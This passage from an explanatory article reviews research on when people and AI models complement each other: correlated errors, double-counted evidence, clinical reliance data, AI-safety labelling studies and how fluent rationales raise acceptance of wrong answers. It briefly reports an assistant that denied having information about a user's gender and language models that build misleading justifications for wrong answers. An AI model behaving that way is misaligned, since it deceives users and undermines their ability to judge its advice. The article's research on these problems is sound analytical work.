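| 0.60 | 73.6% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 86.4% | 84% |

A "perfect choice" means that the user picks the right answer whenever the two parties disagree. Even this user is wrong when both parties are wrong. If each party alone is right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.60, a perfect choice adds only 6.4 percentage points.

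Real users choose less well. If a user picks the party that is right in 60% of disagreements, the gain is 3.2 percentage points when the correlation between the two parties' errors is 0, and 1.3 points when it is 0.60. As the correlation rises, the parties agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A user who assumes the errors are independent will be 94% sure of an answer that both parties gave, when the true probability that it is right may be 84%.

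The same error correlation can limit the gain more when the parties differ in accuracy. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their error correlation cannot exceed about 0.51. At that maximum, the weaker party makes every mistake the stronger one makes, plus others, so even always choosing the better of their two answers would be right only 90% of the time.

### Counting the same evidence twice

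*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of advice into two parts. For squared error and similar measures, the gain equals the value of the new information in the advice minus the loss from using the advice badly. Someone who combines the information correctly has no such loss, so access to the advice cannot make their decisions worse on average. But someone who treats the advice as independent evidence when it overlaps with what they already know can lose more than the new information is worth.

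Suppose the nurse predicts hospital stays by averaging ten equally informative clues, with an error variance of 16. A weaker model averages four clues, three of which the nurse has already used. Counting each of the eleven distinct clues once would give the lowest variance, 14.5. If the nurse assumes the model is independent and gives it a weight of 4/14, the three shared clues are counted twice and the variance rises to 16.3. The nurse would have predicted better by ignoring the model, even though it used a new clue.

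A stronger model with the same overlap would help. If it averages eight clues, six of which the nurse already knows, the variance falls to 14.8 despite the double counting. Amin and colleagues find this pattern at intermediate levels of overlap. When overlap is low, even a weak model helps a user who double-counts. When overlap is very high, assistance never gives the best result, and the user should work alone until the model is good enough to decide alone. They argue that overlap depends mainly on the field, because a better model drawing on the same sources adds familiar and new clues in about the same proportions.

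Counting overlapping evidence twice is particularly misleading when a condition is rare. In one example, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one positive result, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two, it is 83% if the doctor and the model err independently, but only about 9% if the model also flags half of the healthy people whom the doctor wrongly flags.

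Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists mistakenly treated a model's predictions as independent of their own information. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance.

### Not knowing how good the model is

A user must know how accurate the model is to give its answer the right weight. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked what a user can safely gain without knowing this. In their basic setup, the quantity to predict, the user's prediction and the model's answer are all normally distributed, and the user already makes the best possible use of their own information.

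The user knows their own accuracy, how much the model's answers vary, and how closely the model's answers follow the user's answers. The user does not know how closely the model's answers follow the truth. This is often realistic, because a scientist can easily ask a model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments, but must run the experiments to find out whether the predictions were right.

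A safe rule for using the advice must never do worse than the user alone, whichever of the possible accuracies turns out to be the real one, and must do better in at least one case. Such a rule needs the model's answers to move with whatever the user has missed. Byun and Wilder show that this relationship has two parts:

covariance of the model's answer with what the user missed = (its covariance with the truth) × (noise share of the user's predictions) − (covariance of the errors)

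Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. The noise share is the part of the variance in the user's predictions that does not come from the truth.

If the errors are not positively correlated, the last term cannot reduce the total. The user then needs only to be sure that the model's covariance with the truth exceeds some positive minimum, and can safely move a small step in the direction of the model's answer. If the errors may be positively correlated, a safe positive step exists only when:

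largest possible error covariance < (minimum covariance with the truth) × (noise share of the user's predictions)

For a user and a model to gain from working together, the model's answers must be certain, given what the user knows, to covary more with the truth than with the user's own predictions. A model that mostly repeats the user's predictions does not meet this condition.

Suppose the true marks have a variance of 100, the teacher's predictions have a mean squared error of 50, and the model's marks have a variance of 100 and a covariance of 30 with her predictions. If she is sure that the covariance between the model's marks and the true marks is at least 40, she can safely add a tenth of the difference between the model's mark and the average mark to her own prediction. The table compares the mean squared error of this cautious rule with that of the best adjustment she could make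 if she knew the covariance exactly.

| Actual covariance with the true marks | Teacher alone | Cautious rule | Best step if known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (below her minimum) | 50 | 53 | 49 |
| 40 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| 60 | 50 | 45 | 41 |

When the user knows the model's quality, almost any new information helps. Even in the top row, where the model follows the teacher more closely than the truth, she could improve her own answer by moving it slightly away from the model's. Only a covariance of exactly 30 would make the advice useless. If she knows only that the covariance is between 20 and 60, she can't tell which way to move, and moving either way could make her answer worse.

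Byun and Wilder show that the guarantee for errors that are not positively correlated also holds in some cases without normal distributions. They also apply the approach to yes-or-no investment decisions, where the user changes their own choice only if the advice justifies the change at every possible level of accuracy.

Real users may not meet the assumption that they already make the best use of their own information. In one of the paper's forecasting datasets, people's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, compared with 0.154 for the best predictions that could be derived from those same forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, answering 50% every time would give an error of 0.25. People this far from making the best use of their information could gain a lot by correcting their own forecasts, even without a model.

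The theorem also does not guarantee complementarity, because it guarantees an improvement only over the user alone, not over the model alone. If the covariance with the true marks in the example were actually 80, the cautious rule would give the teacher a mean squared error of 41, but copying the model's marks would give 40.

### Knowing each party's accuracy but not the correlation

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) considers the opposite situation, in which a decision maker knows how good each source is but not how the sources are correlated. If there are two possible truths and two possible actions, following the better source and ignoring the other gives the best guaranteed result. Any other strategy could do worse if the sources' errors coincided unfavourably.

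When there are more actions to choose from, several sources can be useful. In the paper's example, a health agency decides whether to give a Covid treatment and whether to give a flu treatment. The agency is guaranteed a payoff of 15 if it bases both decisions on the same symptom, and 17 if it uses cough for the Covid treatment and fever for the flu treatment.

Knowing how confident each party is doesn't solve the problem, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that both parties are calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Even then, any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

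The rule "follow whoever is more confident" shows how this can happen. Suppose the following four kinds of case are equally common.

| User's confidence | Model's confidence | User right | Model right | More confident party right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | | 85% | 85% | 80% |

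The person and the model are each perfectly calibrated, but following whichever is more confident gives worse results than always following either one. Each is overconfident in exactly the cases where the other is less confident, and checking each one's calibration separately does not reveal this.

### Is there a correlation above which nobody can gain?

Guo, Wu and Yiu reached a more precise but more questionable conclusion in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (May 2026). They studied rules that use only the two answers and the confidence behind each. They assumed that each party's evidence follows a normal distribution with equal spread and that confidence reflects its strength. Under these assumptions, they argued that complementarity is possible when the correlation between the parties' errors is below a threshold and impossible otherwise. For equally accurate parties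 whose accuracy is close to 50%, the threshold is about equal to their accuracy.

The paper then applies this approximation to parties who are right 80% of the time and states that they can gain only if their error correlation is below 0.8. Its fuller formula does not support this. For two parties with accuracy a, the threshold is a²/(1 − a), which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy but 3.2 at 80%. Since no correlation can exceed 1, a threshold of 3.2 would never rule out a gain. The paper's sketch of the impossibility proof also suggests that choosing between two equally accurate parties becomes a random guess only as the correlation approaches 1.

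An earlier Bayesian account suggests that the gain from combining a person and a model shrinks gradually as their judgments become more correlated, instead of disappearing at a threshold. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) treats each party as having an underlying score for every possible answer. Under its formula, combining two equally good parties multiplies their ability to distinguish right from wrong answers by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their scores. This is the averaging result in another form, and it implies some gain whenever ρ is below 1.

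For two parties who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, this approach gives a best joint accuracy of about 88% when their mistakes are unrelated, 82% at an error correlation of 0.41, 81% at 0.60 and 80.2% at 0.80. A gain is still possible at 0.80, but it is too small to matter in practice.

Guo and colleagues' own test results also fit a gradual decline. Using existing image classifications by people and machines, they found that combining the answers raised accuracy by 4.2 points below their threshold and by a non-significant 0.3 points above it. A computer combined the answers, so the test did not show whether users could get the same gain. Guo and colleagues also exclude conversations in which a person and a model work out a new answer together, and they warn that overconfident language models may violate their assumptions about confidence.

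Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs of one person and one machine with pairs of two people or two machines, rather than with one party alone. A mixed pair did best when the person and the machine were about equally accurate and their scores were not too strongly correlated. In the study's formula, raising the correlation reduces the mixed pair's accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker party's performance to the stronger party's. Above that ratio, an ideal combination can use the weaker party to correct the stronger one, as with the negative weight on the noisier marker. A computer calculated the study's combinations after learning the correlation from cases with known answers, which few users could do in their heads.

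### What users do when they disagree with the model

In October 2026, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, took a different approach that requires no normal curves or particular error correlation. They consider yes-or-no decisions and start with users who never change an answer that the model agrees with. For these users, complementarity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

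- When the user keeps their own answer against the advice, they are right more often than wrong ("human correction").
- When the user switches to the model's answer, they are right more often than wrong ("algorithmic correction").

The user who judged 100 hotel reviews earlier meets both conditions. In the 24 disagreements where they kept their own answer, they were right 14 times and wrong 10 times, which is why the joint decisions had 4 more correct answers than the model alone (74 against 70). In the 21 where they switched to the model's answer, they were right 15 times and wrong 6 times, which is why the joint decisions had 9 more correct answers than the user alone (74 against 65).

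The conditions are exact because they are a way of counting results, so they always hold but cannot predict whether a new pair will succeed. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity can be measured only once the correct answers are known, so a user cannot rely on it to choose whom to believe when making a decision.

Some users change their answer even when the model agrees with it. Campagner and colleagues account for this by subtracting the number of shared mistakes the user corrects from the number of shared right answers the user changes to wrong ones. Complementarity then requires both of the differences above to be larger than this net loss.

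They applied the conditions to seven sets of medical decisions, in which clinicians answered before and after seeing a model's advice. In the last two columns, the first number is how many final answers were right, and the second is how many were wrong. The perfect-choice figures follow from the published counts.

| Task | User alone | Model alone | Joint | Perfect choice | Kept own answer | Switched |
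|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
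| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

Complementarity occurred in the last three. In the other four, shared mistakes were not the main obstacle, because always choosing correctly between the user's answer and the model's would have beaten the model by about 9 points or more. Users lost most of that gain by keeping their own answer too often.

To avoid these failures, clinicians needed to trust the model more, or at least to recognise more often when it was right. In the knee study, clinicians who started with a wrong answer rejected right advice in 238 of 284 cases. When clinicians in the four studies did switch answers, they were right to do so at least twice as often as they were wrong. These counts are evidence against Campagner and colleagues' description of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it.

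Five of the seven studies used simulated advice, so the researchers' choices partly determined how often the user and the model were wrong together. In the colorectal study, which used a real model, both were wrong in 13% of cases. Clinicians corrected 245 of these 1,371 shared mistakes on a second look, but they also changed 173 answers from right to wrong when both they and the model had been correct, for a net gain of less than one percentage point.

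## How often people and models make the same mistakes

Models can pick up people's mistakes from human text, labels and approval. When a model is trained on human approval, raters mark down answers that contain mistakes they notice, and training makes those mistakes rarer. Raters don't penalize the mistakes they miss, so the mistakes that remain after training are likely to be ones that users miss too.

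There are also reasons to expect people and models to make different mistakes. A model learns from a huge number of writers, so their individual slips largely average out. Developers also train models on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics, and this training doesn't depend on human approval. And models have weaknesses that people don't share, such as miscounting the objects in a picture.

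### Which questions are hard

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the respondent chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The stove doesn't heat soup on the table, but both people and models often chose "warmer".

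People were right 71% of the time. The model that resembled them most, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time and had trouble with mostly the same types of question (a correlation of 0.89). People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so carelessness doesn't explain the human errors.

The 0.89 figure compares average difficulty across types of question, so it doesn't measure how often a person and a model miss the same question. Within each type, the resemblance was only moderate. The more accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), resembled people less.

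*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that across 19 types of question, models tended to do worst where people did best (a correlation of −0.64). People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects and read text in images. But the exam's writers designed every question to make models fail, so it probably exaggerates how much people and models differ. People and models also answered somewhat different sets of questions.

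*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models' errors fell into categories in human-like proportions. Even a close similarity of this kind would not show how often a person and a model err on the same cases, because they can make the same kinds of mistakes on different ones.

### A correlation of 0.96

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human and model errors on two sets of predictions. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the correlation between the errors of human forecasters and GPT-5 was 0.96. On 43 social science survey experiments, where people and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of each effect, it was 0.22.

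When forecasting errors have a correlation of 0.96, averaging two equally accurate forecasts hardly helps, but that correlation may be weak evidence that people and GPT-5 reason alike. The prompts in the paper's appendix define a human forecaster's error as the outcome minus the forecast. If the researchers calculated the correlation from such errors, the human and GPT-5 errors both include the same chance variation in the outcome.

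Suppose the events are coin tosses, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. A person and a model each forecast 0.5 plus some random noise of their own, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the coin lands heads, both forecasts are about 0.5 too low, and if it lands tails, both are about 0.5 too high. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's noise has a variance of 0.01, so:

error correlation = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

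These two forecasters have no mistakes in common. The right forecast is 0.5, and their departures from it are unrelated.

Byun and Wilder's theorem also concerns a different correlation, which measures whether the two forecasts rise and fall together among events with the same outcome. In the coin example they don't, so this correlation is 0.

A figure of 0.96 can't establish that people and GPT-5 share mistakes, though this doesn't prove that they forecast independently. A better test is whether adding GPT-5's forecasts to the human ones improved accuracy. It did not once the researchers had statistically corrected the human forecasts, since the mean squared error was 0.154 with or without GPT-5. However, their rule for combining the forecasts was deliberately cautious and could have missed a small gain.

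The human forecasts' mean squared error of 0.514 before correction is another reason to be careful with the ForecastBench results. For yes-or-no outcomes, reversing every forecast, so that 30% becomes 70%, would lower that error to 0.486 or less. Forecasters are rarely so consistently wrong. Some of the outcomes or forecasts may have been entered the wrong way round, although the paper doesn't discuss this.

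The 0.22 is easier to believe because an effect size is a measured quantity and depends less on chance than a single yes-or-no event does. It may still be somewhat too high, because an experiment's measured effect differs from the true effect by chance, and that difference is part of both the human error and the model's.

### Asking a model to disagree

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the prompt. The table shows four of the prompts and the model's own mean squared error for each.

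| Prompt | ForecastBench: correlation | ForecastBench: model's error | Experiments: correlation | Experiments: model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.216 | 0.0285 |
| Estimate the human error and adjust for it | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.175 | 0.0230 |
| Reason differently from a first attempt | 0.966 | 0.461 | 0.213 | 0.0185 |
| Go against typical forecasters | 0.498 | 0.216 | −0.338 | 0.0351 |

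Only one of the 12 tested combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. That combination paired the social science experiments with the contrarian prompt, which asked for "an unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

The contrarian prompt made GPT-5-mini's predictions less accurate on their own but more useful when combined with the corrected human predictions. The combination reduced the mean squared error by 6.5% with the contrarian prompt, compared with 2.7% without it. Both gains are small, partly because people were much better than the model at this task.

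On ForecastBench, the same prompt cut GPT-5's error by more than half. It would be strange for deliberately unreasonable forecasts to be so much more accurate than sincere ones, so the result adds to the suspicion that some of the data were reversed. The improvement hardly helped people, because the combined error fell only from 0.154 to 0.153.

The prompt for correcting human errors defined the error as the truth minus the human forecast, then told the model to adjust "in the opposite direction". If people forecast 40% and the truth is 60%, the error is +20 points, so a model that followed the prompt literally would lower the forecast, moving it away from the truth. The failure on ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can anticipate people's mistakes.

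A correlation measured on one topic may not hold for another. The researchers worked out how to combine human and model predictions on some topics, then applied the same combination to a different topic. Its error was six times as large as that of a combination fitted to the new topic for experiments on attitudes to immigration, but about the same for experiments on how issues are framed.

### Judging whether AI systems behave safely

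*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most detailed measurements so far. The researchers collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI systems, such as whether an assistant's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. They used the most common answer among three people as a human committee's answer, and compared these committees with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

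| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committees answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 65.3%. The best possible score from choosing between their answers was 78.0%, because both were wrong on the other 22%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only 13%, and the best possible score would have been 87%. Shared mistakes therefore lowered the best possible score by 9 points, but it was still almost 13 points above Sonnet's.

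On the questions set aside for testing, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. The committees were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. This is consistent with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that more accurate models share more of their errors with each other. A second model may cost less than a human adviser, but it is less likely to correct the first model's mistakes.

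On some tasks, people and Sonnet had opposite biases. In one set of household tasks, people were too cautious and Sonnet was not cautious enough. People correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only 1 that people accepted. Combining their judgments well could have cancelled part of both biases.

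The 78.0% probably overstates what people and models could achieve together in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues chose questions that a screening model got wrong at least 30% of the time, which left people many errors to correct. The figure also assumes perfect choices between answers, so it includes lucky guesses. If Sonnet gets a yes-or-no question wrong, a committee that tosses a coin will be right half the time, but nobody could know in advance which tosses would be right.

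Medical diagnosis shows a similar amount of overlap. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared physicians with several language models on written cases. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and in those cases an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. That is close to the result in the safety study, where the human committees were right on 37% of the questions Sonnet missed. The accuracy figures published in the colorectal study described earlier imply a correlation of roughly 0.36 between clinicians' errors and the model's.

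### How advice makes errors more alike

All these correlations describe people who hadn't seen the model's answer. Shi and colleagues also gave some people three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order. Others worked through smaller questions prepared by Gemini, which had already answered most of them.

| Help | Committee accuracy, all questions | When the model alone was wrong | When the model alone was right |
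|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed when people received a model's advice, but their mistakes became much more like the model's. The error correlation implied by the figures rose from 0.39 to 0.62 with Sonnet's help and from 0.41 to 0.68 with Gemini's. People were then about as likely to share a model's mistakes as another model would be. Someone who always chose the better of Sonnet's answer and the committee's would have scored about 78% before the committee received advice and 72% after.

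The researchers recruited the groups separately and could not show that they had assigned people at random, so differences between the participants may explain part of the change. But the same pattern appeared with both models and both kinds of help.

In one example, an assistant answered a user as if he were male, then denied having any information about his gender. The correct label for this denial was "deceptive", and all three people who labeled it without help chose that. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the denial was truthful. Two of the three people who saw Sonnet's suggestions agreed, although the suggestions also included the correct answer.

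Keeping the human and model answers separate avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose between them. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for choosing in each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. A model's confidence was an unreliable guide to when people would do better. When Sonnet gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, people were more often right on questions about culture, but Sonnet was more often right on reasoning puzzles.

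### Shared mistakes or badly used advice?

The best-known evidence that people and models often do poorly together is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations according to Guo and colleagues. The meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it mostly covers systems older than today's chatbots. According to MIT Sloan, where Vaccaro and colleagues work, combinations were most promising for creating content and for tasks where people outperform AI.

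The 2026 review of generative AI described earlier found a larger shortfall, 0.35 standard deviations. The two figures cover different tasks and the newer set is small, so they don't show that the problem has worsened. However, better models have evidently not removed it.

Shared mistakes can reduce the possible gain from working together to zero, but they can't explain why a person and a model together do worse than the better of the two alone. Even if both are always wrong on the same cases, the person can match that level by always going with the better one's answer. The pair does worse only if the person uses the model's advice badly.

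"Badly" here means judged with hindsight, since users often don't know which party is better. Part of the shortfall may also come from using the higher of the two measured accuracies as the baseline. Suppose a person and a model each have a true accuracy of 70%, but an experiment measures each accuracy with a typical error of 3 percentage points. The higher measurement will average 71.7%, so a joint accuracy of 70% will seem to fall 1.7 points short. This effect is smaller in larger experiments and when one party is clearly better.

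*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Shared mistakes can't explain why the model helped physicians so little, because those who submitted its answers unchanged would have done much better, however many mistakes they shared with it.

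The safety study supports the same conclusion, because perfect choices would have beaten Sonnet by almost 13 points, while real users gained nothing. In these experiments, people lost more by using advice badly than by sharing the model's mistakes. But a user who accepts wrong advice turns a mistake that only the model would have made into a shared one, and comparing the user's final answer with the model's won't reveal it.

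### Training models to complement people

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible on its own. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) argues that this ignores how people use the model's advice, and proposes minimising errors in the final decision instead. That requires a second model that predicts what the user will decide, given the case, their own judgment and the advice.

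People do not always make the best decisions with the most accurate model. Suppose the teacher has to pass or fail 70 short essays and 30 long ones, and is much better at judging the short ones.

| | Short essays right (of 70) | Long essays right (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 66 | 12 | 78 |
| Model A | 65 | 20 | 85 |
| Model B | 50 | 28 | 78 |
| Teacher, using A for long essays only | 66 | 20 | 86 |
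| Teacher, using B for long essays only | 66 | 28 | 94 |

Model B is less accurate than Model A but helps the teacher more, because it does well on the essays she tends to get wrong. She benefits only if she knows when to follow it. If she followed B on every essay, she would get 78 right, compared with 85 if she followed A. Training a model for the joint decision therefore works only as well as its developers can predict what users will do.

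A complementary model must disagree with its users when they are wrong, which may make them trust it less. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* describes this as a trade-off between complementing people's judgment and agreeing with it, and proposes an ensemble of models that adapts to what the user needs.

Another approach limits how the advice may fail. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) distinguishes between advice that leads people to lose a right answer they already had and advice that fails to supply one they had missed. In an online experiment, people recovered more missed answers when the algorithm's target rate for failing to supply them was 50% rather than 70%. The researchers could adjust this recovery rate without predicting how each person would behave or how much they trusted the system.

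Training a program to choose between a person's answer and a model's has worked less well. Shi and colleagues trained one on 794 questions with records of whether people and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had been right. On new questions, it chose the human answer 96% of the time and was more accurate than both the people and the model on only two of the eight question sets. This is sensible when people are usually better than the model, but it makes little use of the cases where the model could have corrected them.

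## How fluent rationales raise acceptance of wrong advice

To gain from a model's advice, a user has to accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. A rationale, meaning the reasons a model gives for its answer, should help with both. Good reasons should persuade the user to accept a right answer, and a gap or contradiction should expose a wrong one.

Two measures show whether this happens. Discrimination is how much more often users accept right answers than wrong ones:

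discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

False trust is the share of the answers a user judges correct that are actually wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets half right. The table compares a user who sees only the answers with the same user given two kinds of rationale.

| | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Discrimination | False trust | Correct judgements (of 100) |
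|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 30 | 20 | 20 points | 40% | 60 |
| Persuasive rationale | 40 | 30 | 20 points | 43% | 60 |
| Informative rationale | 40 | 10 | 60 points | 20% | 80 |

With the persuasive rationale, the user accepts 70 answers instead of 50 but is no better at telling which are right. In cases where the user first disagreed with the model, this ability, called discrimination, equals the sum of the two reliance ratios described earlier, minus 1.

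A rationale that persuades users without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones can still improve their judgements if the model is usually right. If the model got 80 of the 100 questions right, and the user accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the earlier example, the rationale would raise the number of correct judgements from 60 to 72. If the model got only 20 right, the rationale would lower that number from 60 to 48.

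With numerical advice, a persuasive rationale raises the weight on advice, so more of the model's bias reaches the joint decision.

### Explanations and sources

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the decisions that people and the AI made together. Chatbots were not yet in common use, and many AI explanations were highlighted words or lists of influential factors, whereas a language model gives its reasons in fluent prose.

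Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested LLM-written explanations on 308 adults in the United States in August 2024. Each participant answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Before answering, they saw a prepared answer, which was wrong half the time. It came with an explanation written by GPT-4o, links to three sources, both, or neither.

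| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Participants who saw an answer without a rationale accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The study used questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answers probably looked more plausible than the right ones.

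Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7, averaged over the conditions with and without sources. Sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10.

When no sources were given, participants found justifications for wrong answers about as convincing as those for right answers, rating them 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%.

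The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking the model why each one was correct. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that language models often respond to such requests by reframing the question or selecting details that favour the wrong answer. A user could accidentally cause the same problem by asking a chatbot why something is true instead of whether it is true.

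In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who left the sources unopened and 20% for those who had no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful, and even they accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and the researchers warn that poor or invented ones might make wrong answers more convincing.

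Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One had more than two thirds of South America's people living in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. This comparison is weak because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and those three questions may have differed in other ways. Still, the 70% acceptance rate suggests that many people miss a contradiction they could find with simple arithmetic.

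### Displayed reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Some products show users this reasoning trace, and others show a summary. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared traces and summaries with explanations written after the answer. The participants were high school graduates, who saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from India's engineering entrance exams. Each participant judged whether eight answers were correct, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers chose problems that participants would struggle to solve without depending on what the model provided.

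| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Explanation of why it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

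In Palod and colleagues' study, only the one-sided explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers, by 4 points. The full trace left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, so participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved as much as it did with arguments for and against. False trust was highest when participants saw only the answer. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them and increase false trust.

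The researchers attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to the participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to the groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

The differences are also too uncertain to rank the formats. Each group had 25 people who judged four right and four wrong answers, so each acceptance rate has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference in discrimination between two groups has a standard error of about 10 points, and the largest difference in the table is 15.

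Participants were poor judges of whether a rationale had helped them. They called the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases and the trace in only 57%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Most of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so they may have taken a confusing trace as a sign of a wrong answer.

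A rationale can also mislead users by leaving out something important, even if every step in it is sound. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past decisions, then judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they made their own decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model both had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, and the researchers told them that the model did not have it.

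The correct decisions depended on a score:

score = 1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

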